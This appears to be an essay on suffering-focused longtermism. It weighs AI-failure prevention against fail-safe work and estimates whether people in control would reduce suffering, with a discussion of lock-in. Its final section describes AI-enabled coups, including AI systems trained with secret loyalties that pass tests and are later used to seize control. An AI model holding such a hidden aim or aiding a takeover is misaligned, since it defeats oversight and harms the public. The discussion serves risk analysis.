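The post asks why dystopian worlds would be so dystopian if the people in them had the ability and motivation to stop the suffering. This is a good question, but it can make the objection seem stronger than it is, because it looks at futures after people have acted or failed to act.

Suppose ten severe futures would each contain 20 units of suffering if nobody acted. In five of them people remove 90% of it, and in the other five they do nothing. People have then removed 45% of the suffering across all ten. But someone who picked out the worst futures by their final suffering would find only the five where nobody acted, because the other five would be down to 2 units each. They might wrongly conclude that the option never works where it is needed.

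This is why D has to mean the suffering that would occur if nobody later acted to reduce it. The objection succeeds only if whatever makes D large also makes people less likely to act, and that depends on the cause.

Suppose a small group runs the economy on digital workers that suffer, and the group does not care. Its indifference is why there is so much suffering and why nobody stops it, so the objection applies in full. Now suppose that a hundred competing companies use such workers, and most of their owners would like to stop but can't afford to stop alone. A treaty or a law could change the outcome by coordinating them, although the competition that created the problem would also make agreement difficult.

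The objection is weakest where the suffering comes from an honest mistake. A society might create vast numbers of digital minds, sincerely believing that they feel nothing. D would be enormous even though the people in charge were kind, and a scientific discovery could lead them to stop. Suppose that a quarter of severe futures are like this, and that people in them eventually remove 80% of the suffering. They remove 0.05 × 20 × 0.8 = 0.8 units on average, more than the 0.72 units people remove in all the mild futures together. The total is then 1.52 units, which raises the gain from prevention from 0.059 to about 0.067, still less than the gain from fail-safe work.

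Brauner and Grosse-Holz attribute most expected disvalue to futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, so honest mistakes account for little of it. Someone who thinks confusion about which beings can suffer is a bigger danger than cruelty or neglect should expect the option to reduce more suffering.

### Why some option value survives

Gloor thinks the option makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so, and he gives three reasons.

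Some risk of suffering will remain even after long and careful reflection. In the running example, this is the suffering in mild futures. It is worth removing, but it makes up only 0.8 of the 4.8 units, so even removing all of it wouldn't reduce the total much.

Another is that later people will know more, and what they learn may change which risks seem largest. They might find, for instance, that the universe already contains a lot of suffering, so that the greater danger is failing to relieve it. Replying to a reader in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, either Brauner or Grosse-Holz wrote that it would not be surprising if such "S-risks by omission" mattered a lot.

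Brauner and Grosse-Holz put numbers on this possibility, which they call wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings people would come to care about, and that future altruists would then use a quarter of their resources to relieve suffering. They also assume that future people put forty times as many resources into goals we would endorse as into directly opposed ones. In expectation, about 5% of these resources then go to relieving existing suffering and 2.5% to creating new suffering, so humanity relieves twice as much as it creates. They treat this as an upper bound, because there may not be enough existing suffering to use up these resources.

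This possibility avoids much of the objection. Suffering elsewhere in the universe does not depend on who rules the Earth, so it would be as great under kind and capable people as under tyrants. The negative covariance disappears for this part of the total. For prevention to match fail-safe work in the running example, people would have to relieve about 2.1 units of this suffering on average in futures where humans control AI, assuming that nobody would relieve it after an AI failure. Whether they could depends on how much of this suffering exists and how much of it they could reach, and nobody has good evidence on either.

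Gloor's remaining reason applies to people who are unsure whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones. If many people eventually decide that it does, the future will probably contain more of what they value than now seems likely. This can matter a lot to someone who is unsure, but it doesn't help a funder who counts only suffering. For that funder, the same reasoning supports the objection, because futures in which most people decide that suffering matters most are likely to contain less of it.

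A more general argument for the option is that any model of the future may be wrong in ways the model cannot show, and later people will have seen more of how things turned out. To dismiss the option entirely, one would have to show that people today decide at least as well as anyone ever will. This is a good reply to someone who sets u at zero everywhere. But the objection can hold even if later people know far more than we do, as long as the best informed are not in charge of the futures with the most suffering. Even a strong supporter of keeping options open can accept that the fail-safe work the same money could have paid for might be worth more.

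### How far the objection applies to AI failure

Gloor draws this conclusion about extinction risks that do not come from AI, and ends the passage by giving high priority to AI policy and to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So a funder can't simply apply the objection from the extinction debate to prevention.

One difference is which futures count as human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "(post-)human space colonization" for any settlement that begins with human civilisation, including settlement by an AI system that humans no longer control. They give misaligned AI as their example of a bad agent that would not use the option. For a funder comparing prevention with fail-safe work, futures settled by uncontrolled AI are AI failures, and their suffering belongs in L.

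In the running example, if humanity survives, there is a 0.2 chance of an AI failure with 10 units of suffering and a 0.8 chance of human control with 4.8 units. Expected suffering is therefore 2 + 3.84 = 5.84 units. If people reduce suffering only in mild futures, they remove 0.8 × 0.72 ≈ 0.58 units, or about 10% of the total. Counting only the futures under human control, they remove 15%. Leaving out the AI failures makes the option look better, but most of the objection remains because some human-controlled futures are also severe.

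DiGiovanni, also reprinted in the post, says that futures with s-risks tend to be ones where typical human values have lost control, and that AI systems that permanently disempower humans may cause s-risks. This is a further reason to favour prevention, because preventing an AI failure removes one of the main ways compassionate people could lose control. The formula already includes this benefit. Moving 0.01 of probability away from an AI failure with an L of 10 avoids 0.1 units, which is part of the 0.059 that prevention gains. A funder who added 0.1 again as "option value" would count it twice, get 0.159, and think prevention was twice as good as fail-safe work.

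Another commenter under the post points out that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control later and ending up in a worst case. A programme that prevents an AI failure this decade may only postpone it. The x in the formula should therefore count only the reduction in the probability that a failure ever happens. If half of the failures a programme prevents happen later anyway, its x falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and its gain halves.

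The objection also suggests spending money on something other than prevention or fail-safe work. The post's author does not recommend making extinction more likely, and thinks some effort should go into preventing the worst outcomes. Under human control, that could mean making people more likely to act in severe futures, for example through laws that protect digital minds before anyone builds an industry on them. Raising u in severe futures by one percentage point would remove 0.04 units if humans keep control, or 0.032 after allowing for the 0.2 chance that they don't. If people never act in severe futures in the example, the option adds only 0.01 × 0.72 ≈ 0.007 units to the prevention programme.

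## Estimating whether people in control would choose to reduce suffering

Two of the four parts of u depend on what people in control want: w, the chance that they use the option, and g, the suffering they add on purpose. A single guess at how good future people will be isn't enough to estimate either. Indifferent people, for example, have a low w because they leave suffering alone, and a low g because they have no reason to add to it.

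### Why cruelty should be rarer than compassion

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future people will want for others with what we would want for others after long and careful reflection. These preferences can be parallel (future people want the same things we would), anti-parallel (they want exactly what we would want to avoid), or orthogonal (each group values things the other is indifferent to).

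If future people care about moral reflection, they will probably do it better than we can, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their preferences to end up closer to ours than to the opposite of ours. If future people don't reflect, their values may drift, but there are vastly more ways to want something unrelated to our values than to want the exact opposite. A civilisation whose values drift at random might come to care about perfectly round planets, but it is very unlikely to want to produce as much agony as possible.

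This is a good argument for a low g and a much weaker one for a high w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that the people in control have parallel preferences, a 55% chance that they have orthogonal ones and a 5% chance that they have anti-parallel ones. Compassionate rulers are then eight times as likely as cruel ones, but w is only about 0.4, because rulers with orthogonal preferences do nothing to reduce suffering. They may also cause a lot of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people developed the technology behind factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted to harm animals. Suffering caused as a by-product belongs in D.

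Better tools raise w in their account by making it easier to act on compassion. Someone who finds a badly injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying them home and nursing them. Treating digital workers well might take even less sacrifice. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but the makers of a digital mind can choose a different design, so even a maker who cares only slightly might choose one that doesn't suffer.

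A funder who gives priority to suffering has reason to discount this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add suffering and happiness on one scale, so people who share their values might accept a great deal of suffering in return for even more happiness. A funder who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering would say those people had failed to use the option. More reflection may not remove the disagreement. Evolution favours animals that find their lives worth living, and cultures that discourage having children tend to die out, so any civilisation that lasts will probably lean towards thinking that more life is worth the suffering it brings.

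Well-meaning people in control would also have to extend their concern to whoever is suffering. Someone in the 1920s who predicted a century of moral progress would have been right about a lot but would not have foreseen factory farming. People may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with chickens, since digital minds might not have faces or cry out.

### Whether reflection brings people to the same values

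If careful thought led nearly everyone to the right values and made them want to act on them, w would be high almost regardless of who held power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls this possibility WAM-convergence, for widespread (most people with power take part), accurate (they reach the correct view of what makes the future good) and motivational (they want to promote it). On this view, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future, because the dictator would eventually work out what is valuable and start to want it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

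The relevant motivation is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor and believes this is best lacks that general wish if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better. For w, wanting a particular good thing is often enough. A ruler who hates to see anyone suffer will act on the suffering they can see. The general wish matters when the suffering is of an unfamiliar kind and somebody has to look for it.

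People already agree widely that health, wealth and freedom are good, which might look like the beginning of convergence. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt it:

- Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different goals can agree about them. Once everyone has plenty, they have to decide what the wealth is for. A life designed for the most pleasure and a life designed to satisfy the most preferences may then look nothing alike.
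- People gain by conforming. The Mormon Church had endorsed polygamy, and the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
- People have done very little moral reflection so far. Walkers who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

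The first of these reasons should lower the estimate of w more than it might seem. Employers benefit from keeping human workers healthy, and governments benefit from keeping voters content, but neither has a selfish reason to prevent pain in a being whose pain doesn't affect its work.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people in control would choose to reduce suffering. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have moved in a direction most people now welcome, but people tend to prefer the values they grew up with. Forethought offers three other explanations for the trend, none of which would keep producing progress indefinitely. It may have been one large wave of change, and a different one could easily have happened instead, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may reward liberal values, in which case the reward could vanish when human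 labour has no economic value. Or countries may have become more alike because that made trade easier and war less likely.

Moral reform has also often depended on people campaigning for themselves through persuasion, protests and strikes. Chickens can't do this, and although digital minds might be able to, Forethought notes that designers could build them never to complain. If a company trained its systems not to report distress, the people in control would lose the signal that has most often led others to act.

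AI advisers far wiser than any human might settle many disputes, especially those that come from factual mistakes or bad logic. But politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Forethought expects many people to treat AI advice the same way, and most to care little about what they would think after a million years of reflection. Even if an adviser knew the argument that would eventually persuade someone, that person might not understand it today, just as a Sumerian priest would not have understood an explanation of online privacy.

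Forethought argues against WAM-convergence mainly by considering both the possibility that there are moral facts and the possibility that there aren't. If there are, the correct view is probably very strange by present standards. People might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they suspect it would demand too much. If there are no moral facts, nothing makes people who reflect from different starting points reach the same view, and they have many details to settle. Even two people who both ended up wanting only to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and what kind of brain or computer produces them best.

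This last argument is weaker against w than against an ideal future. People who disagree about which kind of bliss is best can still agree that agony is bad. To reduce suffering, they need to agree only on which beings can suffer and how much their suffering matters compared with other things. But the problem of motivation applies equally to w, since many people already believe that factory farming is wrong and still buy its products.

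Supporters of a long period of moral reflection argue from past human error. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill says that people throughout history have held abominable beliefs with great confidence. This is a strong reason to want such a period, but it doesn't show that one will happen. People would have to hold off acting on their convictions in the meantime, and malevolent people could take over the process.

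### What MacAskill's 5–10% measures

MacAskill had earlier estimated that, if humanity survives, the future would in expectation be worth less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him to about 10%, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5–10%. This figure measures the value of the whole future compared with the best one achievable, so it is not an estimate of w, even though it comes from an essay about whether people will aim at what is good.

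The two numbers can differ widely in either direction. If humanity ended all suffering on Earth but never used any other planet, the future might score close to 0% because it would achieve almost none of the value that the rest of the universe could hold. Yet people would have used the option to reduce suffering as fully as possible. In another future, nearly every galaxy might be full of flourishing people while one remote region contained an enormous number of digital minds in pain that nobody chose to help. If bad things weigh no more than good ones, this future could score 90%, but w would be zero for the suffering that remained.

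The estimate still matters for how much the funder should trust people to deliberately pursue good outcomes. MacAskill raised his estimate mainly because of trade between people with different values, and trade can also raise w.

### Wealth, trade and threats

One argument is that very rich people run out of ways to spend money on themselves and then spend more on others. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a faint wish to help would eventually direct most of their spending. Forethought thinks this argument has some force but doesn't show that the spending will be altruistic. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or ever more shrines to their own image. Present evidence isn't encouraging either. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year,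 or 6% of that.

The estimate of w depends less on how much people give in total than on how much it would cost to end suffering. Donating 6% of income would be more than enough if building digital workers that don't suffer cost 1% of income and donors chose to spend their money on that, but far too little if building them cost half of income.

Even if most people are indifferent to digital minds, a minority that cares could pay them to treat those minds well, if doing so is cheap. Forethought gives the example of paying to set a caged bird free, where the seller prefers the money and the buyer prefers a free bird. Forethought thinks such trades could work even if the people who care about doing good hold only a millionth of the power. Future technology could also make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people who don't trust each other to trade.

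Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing digital workers so that they don't suffer costs 2% of the economy's output. If the people who care control 5% of output, they can pay for it and have 3% left. If they control 0.5%, they can pay for a quarter of it. If a single ruler who doesn't care controls everything, the people who care can't pay for any of it. Forethought argues more generally that concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone with the right values has something to trade. Trade therefore raises w mostly in mild futures, where many people hold some power, and does little in severe futures, where a small, indifferent group holds it.

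The same willingness to pay makes people vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had not been there. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of what they own to people who make them. Forethought doesn't find it obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would suit everyone and last. They also say they haven't studied the problem in depth and that little has been published about it, partly because discussing threats may encourage them.

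Any threat that someone carries out adds to g, and it can add a lot even if it uses very few resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that minds designed for extreme suffering would suffer much more, for the same resources, than minds that suffer as a side effect of their work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a severe future's resources go to digital workers who suffer 20 units as a by-product. If 1% of resources goes to carrying out threats, and produces fifty times as much suffering per unit of resources as the workers' share does, the threats add another 20 units. Then g is 1, and even a perfect response to the original suffering would only bring the total back to 20 units.

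A funder who raises w because a minority that cares about suffering can trade should also consider raising g, since the two rise together unless people find a way to make trades enforceable and threats useless.

### What people have done with similar choices

None of these arguments is enough to estimate a probability, so it helps to look at how people have behaved when they could have reduced suffering. There is no sample of civilisations to estimate from, but some choices in history are roughly comparable.

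According to Forethought, factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. They expect people to abolish the practice or make it less cruel, because concern for animals is spreading and plant-based or cultured meat may become cheaper to produce. They also note that meat consumption per person has been growing for more than fifty years.

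This is the strongest evidence for a low w, because the option was open the whole time. People became richer, better educated and less violent, and the suffering grew anyway. But the evidence covers only about a century. If a cheaper substitute ended the practice in 2060, a funder looking back would say that people did use the option, though late and for reasons that had little to do with animals. Wild animals are a harder test, because nobody sells a convenient product that ends their suffering as a side effect, and many environmentalists object to interfering with nature.

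Voters have occasionally decided directly how farm animals may be treated. In November 2018 about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum space for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, and banned the sale in the state of products from animals kept in less space. In September 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming, although it would have allowed up to 25 years for the change. In November 2024 almost two thirds of Denver voters rejected a citywide ban on slaughterhouses that would have closed a lamb plant.

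These votes suggest that a majority will accept somewhat higher prices to reduce cruelty but will oppose measures that threaten to remake or close an industry. The value of w depends on what counts as "using the option", so the votes don't show that it is one in three. If any reform counts, w is high but r, the share of suffering that acting removes, is small. If only ending the practice counts, w is low and r is high. An estimate of 0.9 for w and 0.1 for r gives the same product as 0.1 and 0.9, but a funder needs to use the same meaning for both numbers. The voters were citizens of rich democracies deciding about familiar animals, so the results are more relevant to mild futures than to severe ones.

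Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies and paying the owners £20 million in compensation. Forethought notes that many other countries then stopped trading or owning slaves because Britain pressed them to. People with power gave up a profitable cruelty, which is evidence that w can be well above zero even when the cost is high.

How far the abolition of slavery can guide an estimate depends on whether it was bound to happen. If growing wealth and knowledge made it inevitable, other large cruelties might eventually end in a similar way. If it depended on a particular campaign in a country that happened to be the dominant naval power, w depends heavily on who holds power. French history is a reason for caution. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it ended for good only in 1848.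 Enslaved people also resisted and spoke for themselves, which many future victims may be unable to do.

**Opinions about AI systems.** The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies how moral concern spreads, surveyed US adults in 2023. About one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient (able to feel), 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing such AI. This is considerable concern for beings that may not exist, and more than farm animals received for most of history.

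But respondents give up nothing when they answer a survey. The question also stipulated that the AI was sentient, whereas future people would have to judge that for themselves while companies that profit from digital workers told them it wasn't. Support for a ban is relevant mainly to D, since beings that nobody builds can't suffer. It is weak evidence of what people would do once the economy depended on such beings. A review published by the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that AI governance tools could protect animals, but it found that animals' interests were systematically missing. When animals were mentioned, they usually appeared as a resource or as part of an ecosystem, so rules apparently don't always reflect public sympathy.

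If reflection raises w, thinking about an issue should change what people do as well as what they say. In a study published in 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this with 1,332 university students. Some students read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it in a 50-minute class, and the rest did the same with charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charitable-giving group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. The share of purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group.

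A single class changed students' real purchases, which is more than many sceptics would expect. But most students in the meat group still didn't call factory-farmed meat unethical, and nearly half of their purchases still contained meat. Because the class presented arguments on a chosen topic, the result can't show what people would conclude if they reflected freely for centuries. The students also didn't stand to lose an industry or political power by changing their views.

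All of these are single occasions, while w covers the whole period in which the option is open. If each generation had an independent 10% chance of ending some cruelty for good, the chance that one of ten generations would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a low success rate on each occasion could still allow a high w. But generations aren't independent, because whatever stopped one, such as profits or the victims' silence, usually still exists for the next. Reforms can also be temporary, as in France. And late action doesn't undo earlier suffering, so it should lower r even if it raises w.

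### Ways of using control to do harm

Leaving people in control also leaves them able to do terrible things, and the estimate should include this possible disvalue. It is part of g if someone wants the suffering, either for its own sake or because it is useful to them that others suffer. If they would be just as happy without it, the suffering is a by-product and belongs in D.

| Use of control | Example | Where it enters |
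|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | Rulers torture prisoners or simulated minds because they enjoy it | g |
| Retribution | A state punishes wrongdoers or dissidents for centuries | g |
| Threats | A group creates suffering to extract payment | g |
| Accepting suffering for other gains | A society knows its workers suffer and values the output more | D, with a low w |
| Indifference | Nobody asks whether the workers suffer | D, with a low w |

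Retribution may be a bigger danger than sadism. Few people admit to enjoying cruelty, but many sincerely believe that the guilty deserve to suffer, and a regime with advanced technology could make a punishment last as long as it liked. Moral reflection might not end such punishment, because its supporters would think it just. Some people also think that freedom matters more than preventing harm, and would let others run private prisons for digital minds. The jailers' cruelty would then add to g, and everyone else's tolerance would lower w.

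Thoughtful, well-meaning people in charge may still accept suffering for the sake of other gains, which makes it hard to judge whether they would reduce it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to utilitarians, claims that a large fraction of AI developers hold or lean towards the view that one should maximise total pleasure minus suffering across all beings, and that the wider public does not. If this is right and those developers gain unusual influence, they might notice suffering in digital minds sooner than other rulers would, but they might also accept a great deal of it if they expected enough happiness in return. A funder should therefore ask whether future rulers would give weight to suffering and what gains they would accept it for.

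*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, by the forum users jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), sorts suffering risks from AI into three categories: human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with goals nobody intended, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully pursues flawed human values. Only the first happens under human control, so suffering from the other two belongs in L. In most of its examples of misuse, the suffering is also a by-product. Companies that use AI to run factory farms more efficiently, or that create suffering in AI systems while pursuing something else, add to D. Governments that use AI for repression and punishment add to g.

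The warning about flawed values still applies to w under human control. An obedient AI system might carry out its owners' wishes so well that they never have to face the harm those wishes cause. If most people's wishes leave out animals and digital minds, a more obedient system leaves them out more thoroughly. Greater obedience could also lock in such values, making them very hard to change later.

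Prevention could add to the suffering of digital minds. To keep AI systems under human control, developers may deceive them in tests, alter their goals or delete them. If some systems can suffer or have other interests, this safety work might mistreat them on a large scale. The mainstream academic view is that today's language models are unlikely to have any welfare, but later systems may be different. A funder who takes this seriously should reduce a prevention programme's estimated gain by any suffering its methods cause, and use a higher D if the futures it adds would rely on the same methods.

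Even a funder who ended up in charge might lose their ideals or grow used to power, so good intentions today don't guarantee a high w later.

### Setting ranges for w and g

It helps to begin with a description of the people and the cause of the suffering, and to attach numbers afterwards. For each kind of future, a funder can work through these questions:

1. Would the people in control find out about the suffering and believe it was real?
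2. If they believed it, would they care enough to act, or could someone who cared persuade, pay or compel them?
3. If they wanted to act, would they accept the cost, including the cost of moving before their rivals did?
4. Does anyone with power want others to suffer, or profit from threatening it? What share of resources could they devote to it, and how much suffering would those resources produce?

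Multiplying the answers to the first three questions gives w, as long as each answer assumes a yes to the question before it. For a mild future, an estimate of w might be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7. Dividing the deliberate suffering from the fourth question by D gives g.

Severe futures differ so much that one guess for all of them is nearly useless, so the table separates futures caused by honest mistakes, by competition, and by indifferent or cruel rulers. The low, central and high values for each are invented.

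| Kind of future | Share of its group | w | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | all | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 0.02, 0.05 |
| Severe, honest mistake | 0.25 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.05 |
| Severe, trapped by competition | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0.04, 0.15 |
| Severe, indifferent or cruel rulers | 0.5 | 0, 0.02, 0.1 | 0, 0.2, 0.5 |

For severe futures as a group, the central estimate of w is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, with a range of about 0.13 to 0.35. The central estimate of g is 0.11, with a range of 0 to 0.30. The average doesn't need to be weighted by D because all severe futures in the example have the same D.

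The past choices above can help constrain these guesses. For mild futures, the votes and the classroom experiment support a w well above zero but not near 1, unless small reforms count. Factory farming is the best available comparison for a severe future with indifferent people in charge, and after a century it supports a w close to zero. Abolition is a reason not to choose exactly zero. Honest mistakes have no close precedent, because people have always known that the animals they farm feel pain, so that row should have the widest range.

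Some of the low and high values should move together. Someone who picks a high w because caring minorities can trade shouldn't set g to zero unless they also expect protection against threats. Someone who expects cruel rulers should both lower w and raise g.

To see how much the ranges matter, suppose for now that a and r are both 0.9 everywhere. With the central values, u is 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.02 ≈ 0.55 in mild futures and 0.81 × 0.21 − 0.11 ≈ 0.06 in severe ones. Weighting these by each group's share of the suffering gives an overall u of about 0.14, so the prevention programme gains about 0.059 units. Its gain rises to about 0.069 with the most favourable values in the table and falls to about 0.047 with the least favourable. The fail-safe programme gains 0.080 in every case. Even with the best values for mild futures and no deliberate harm anywhere, prevention would need a w of about 0.68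 in severe futures to match that, nearly twice the high estimate.

Deliberate harm deserves at least as much attention as compassion. Under human control, raising w from 0.6 to 0.8 in severe futures that come from honest mistakes removes about 0.16 units, while cutting g from 0.2 to 0.1 in severe futures with indifferent or cruel rulers removes 0.2 units. The value of g under such rulers is also the hardest number to estimate from history.

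## Estimating whether the choice stays open while humans are in control

In the last comparison, a (the chance that the option is still open when people need it) was 0.9 for every kind of future, but that value was only a placeholder. People could lose the ability to change course before they find out which beings suffer, even if humans still run the world.

### When a choice counts as closed

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, analyzes how long institutions could last in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Its definition of lock-in includes more than situations nobody can escape. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

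They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of lock-in, on which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. To apply Ord's definition, an analyst has to specify who would be making the change, which is hard if, for example, someone designed those people to dislike it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that rulers may be fully able to change their views and reshape society but never do so. He considers this a central case of lock-in.

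A feature of the world does not have to exist yet to be locked in. Under a narrower definition collected in *What is lock-in?*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. But MacAskill says that if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building a superintelligent AI, which country it was could matter for the whole future, even though its system of government might change many times over the centuries.

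A dictator who could free every digital worker but never will could be counted as lowering either a or w. The simplest rule is to let w describe the people who hold power when the suffering arises, and to let a be the chance that no closing event happens before those people would act. Under this rule, an indifferent dictator means w is low from the start, while a kind government that fixes its moral code before it understands digital minds lowers a.

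### How people could make their choices permanent

Past rulers died, could not choose the values of the generation that replaced them, and had to rely on officials who might ignore their wishes after their deaths. MacAskill describes several technologies that could remove these limits.

**Constitutions that AI enforces.** A dominant power could train an AI system to understand a constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. The power could then build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It could store copies of the original system in many places and occasionally restart one to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. If the drafters thought that only humans have interests, the system would still interpret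 the constitution that way in a thousand years. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, and if it guaranteed each country control over its internal affairs, neither could intervene to stop cruelty in the other.

Finnveden and colleagues explain how such an institution might keep its values from drifting. It could have many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately, then take the majority view. An extremely cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, including much of philosophy, in which case nobody would be allowed to ask whether its workers suffer. Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful.

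A ruler might hold power indefinitely if medicine stopped ageing or if he trained an AI system to imitate him closely. MacAskill suggests that Stalin, with such AI in the 1950s, could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Reformers could not outlast a cruel or indifferent leader who held power this way.

**Designing future generations.** MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to watch citizens who had been designed to approve of him. A democracy could do similar damage unintentionally if parents and companies made sure that the next generation shared prevailing morals. Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones think differently. If moral progress works the same way, a society that could design its children might never again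 produce people who were shocked by its treatment of animals.

People may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and make them immune to evidence. A zealot could do this to their faith, and ordinary people might do it to prove their loyalty in a bitter political dispute. If the dispute were about whether digital minds can feel, no later discovery could change the minds of people who had fixed their answer. This would do the most harm where the suffering came from an honest mistake, because evidence might otherwise have corrected it.

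**Power in very few hands.** A world dictator never has to hear an argument they don't like, and a world government has no foreign critics. Britain could press other countries to give up the slave trade only because it was one country among many. MacAskill also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, which is a reason to raise g as well as lower a.

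If defending territory became permanently much easier than attacking it, every group could keep whatever territory it held. Outsiders could still try to pay or persuade a cruel regime to end its cruelty, but they could not force it to.

Nearly all of this depends on AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems, but that doesn't mean a must be high. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if people never solve this problem and keep building more capable AI, the likely result is permanent rule by misaligned AI, which is an AI failure and so belongs in p. Where humans do keep control, it is mostly because AI obeys them, and obedient AI gives them the tools for lock-in. A prevention programme that works by making AI obedient therefore helps to supply those tools. If people instead keep control by not building such powerful AI at all, a should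 be much higher.

### How a short hold on power could become permanent

Leaders don't need a perfect plan at the start to stay in power indefinitely. If the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years, they can use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime can stay in power depends on how its risk of losing power changes. As an invented example, suppose its first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. It then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81%. A regime that can't lengthen its periods and faces a 10% risk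 every ten years is almost certain to fall within a few centuries.

So the date that matters may be when a group first gets far enough ahead to start this process, which could be well before anybody can build an AI-enforced constitution. MacAskill thinks it is probably possible to start it now. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have started it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and bases its new institutions on their liberal ideas.

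MacAskill also estimates that, overall, the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity, so most of it would happen in worlds where humans are still in charge.

This estimate could mean that there is a one-in-three chance that events settle everything. In that case, events under human control would have more than a one-in-six chance of closing the option by 2100, and a would be below about 0.83 for anything people did only after that. But the estimate would be the same if events were certain to settle some questions, such as how people divide up the stars, and leave others completely open, such as the treatment of digital minds. Variance also falls when people lock in something good.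 The estimate is a reason to doubt an a of 0.9 for reforms that take a long time, but it can't replace an estimate of a.

Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he names it as one of the weakest points in his case that this century may be the most important ever, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Three ways to lose the choice while humans hold office

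A small group could seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that AI could do these people's work, so plotters would not need to persuade anyone. The AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader or have secret loyalties that tests miss, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post that lists possible routes to lock-in, describes how a secret loyalty might work. Somebody with access to an AI system's training gives it a hidden aim that affects its behaviour only in certain situations. The system passes its tests, and companies and governments install it in critical infrastructure. The plotter then uses it to take control, and uses AI surveillance to prevent organised dissent.

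After a coup, a minority that cares about suffering has no votes and probably no wealth to trade with. The new rulers could still act to reduce suffering, so if the coup happens before the suffering starts, a funder should treat the result as a severe future with a low *w*. If the coup interrupts people who were about to act, it lowers *a*.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people plotting a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to check on those systems. If so, p and the chance of a coup rise together, and work that prevents coups is partly prevention in this report's sense. But a safety measure that gave very few people control of the strongest systems might lower p and still make a coup easier.

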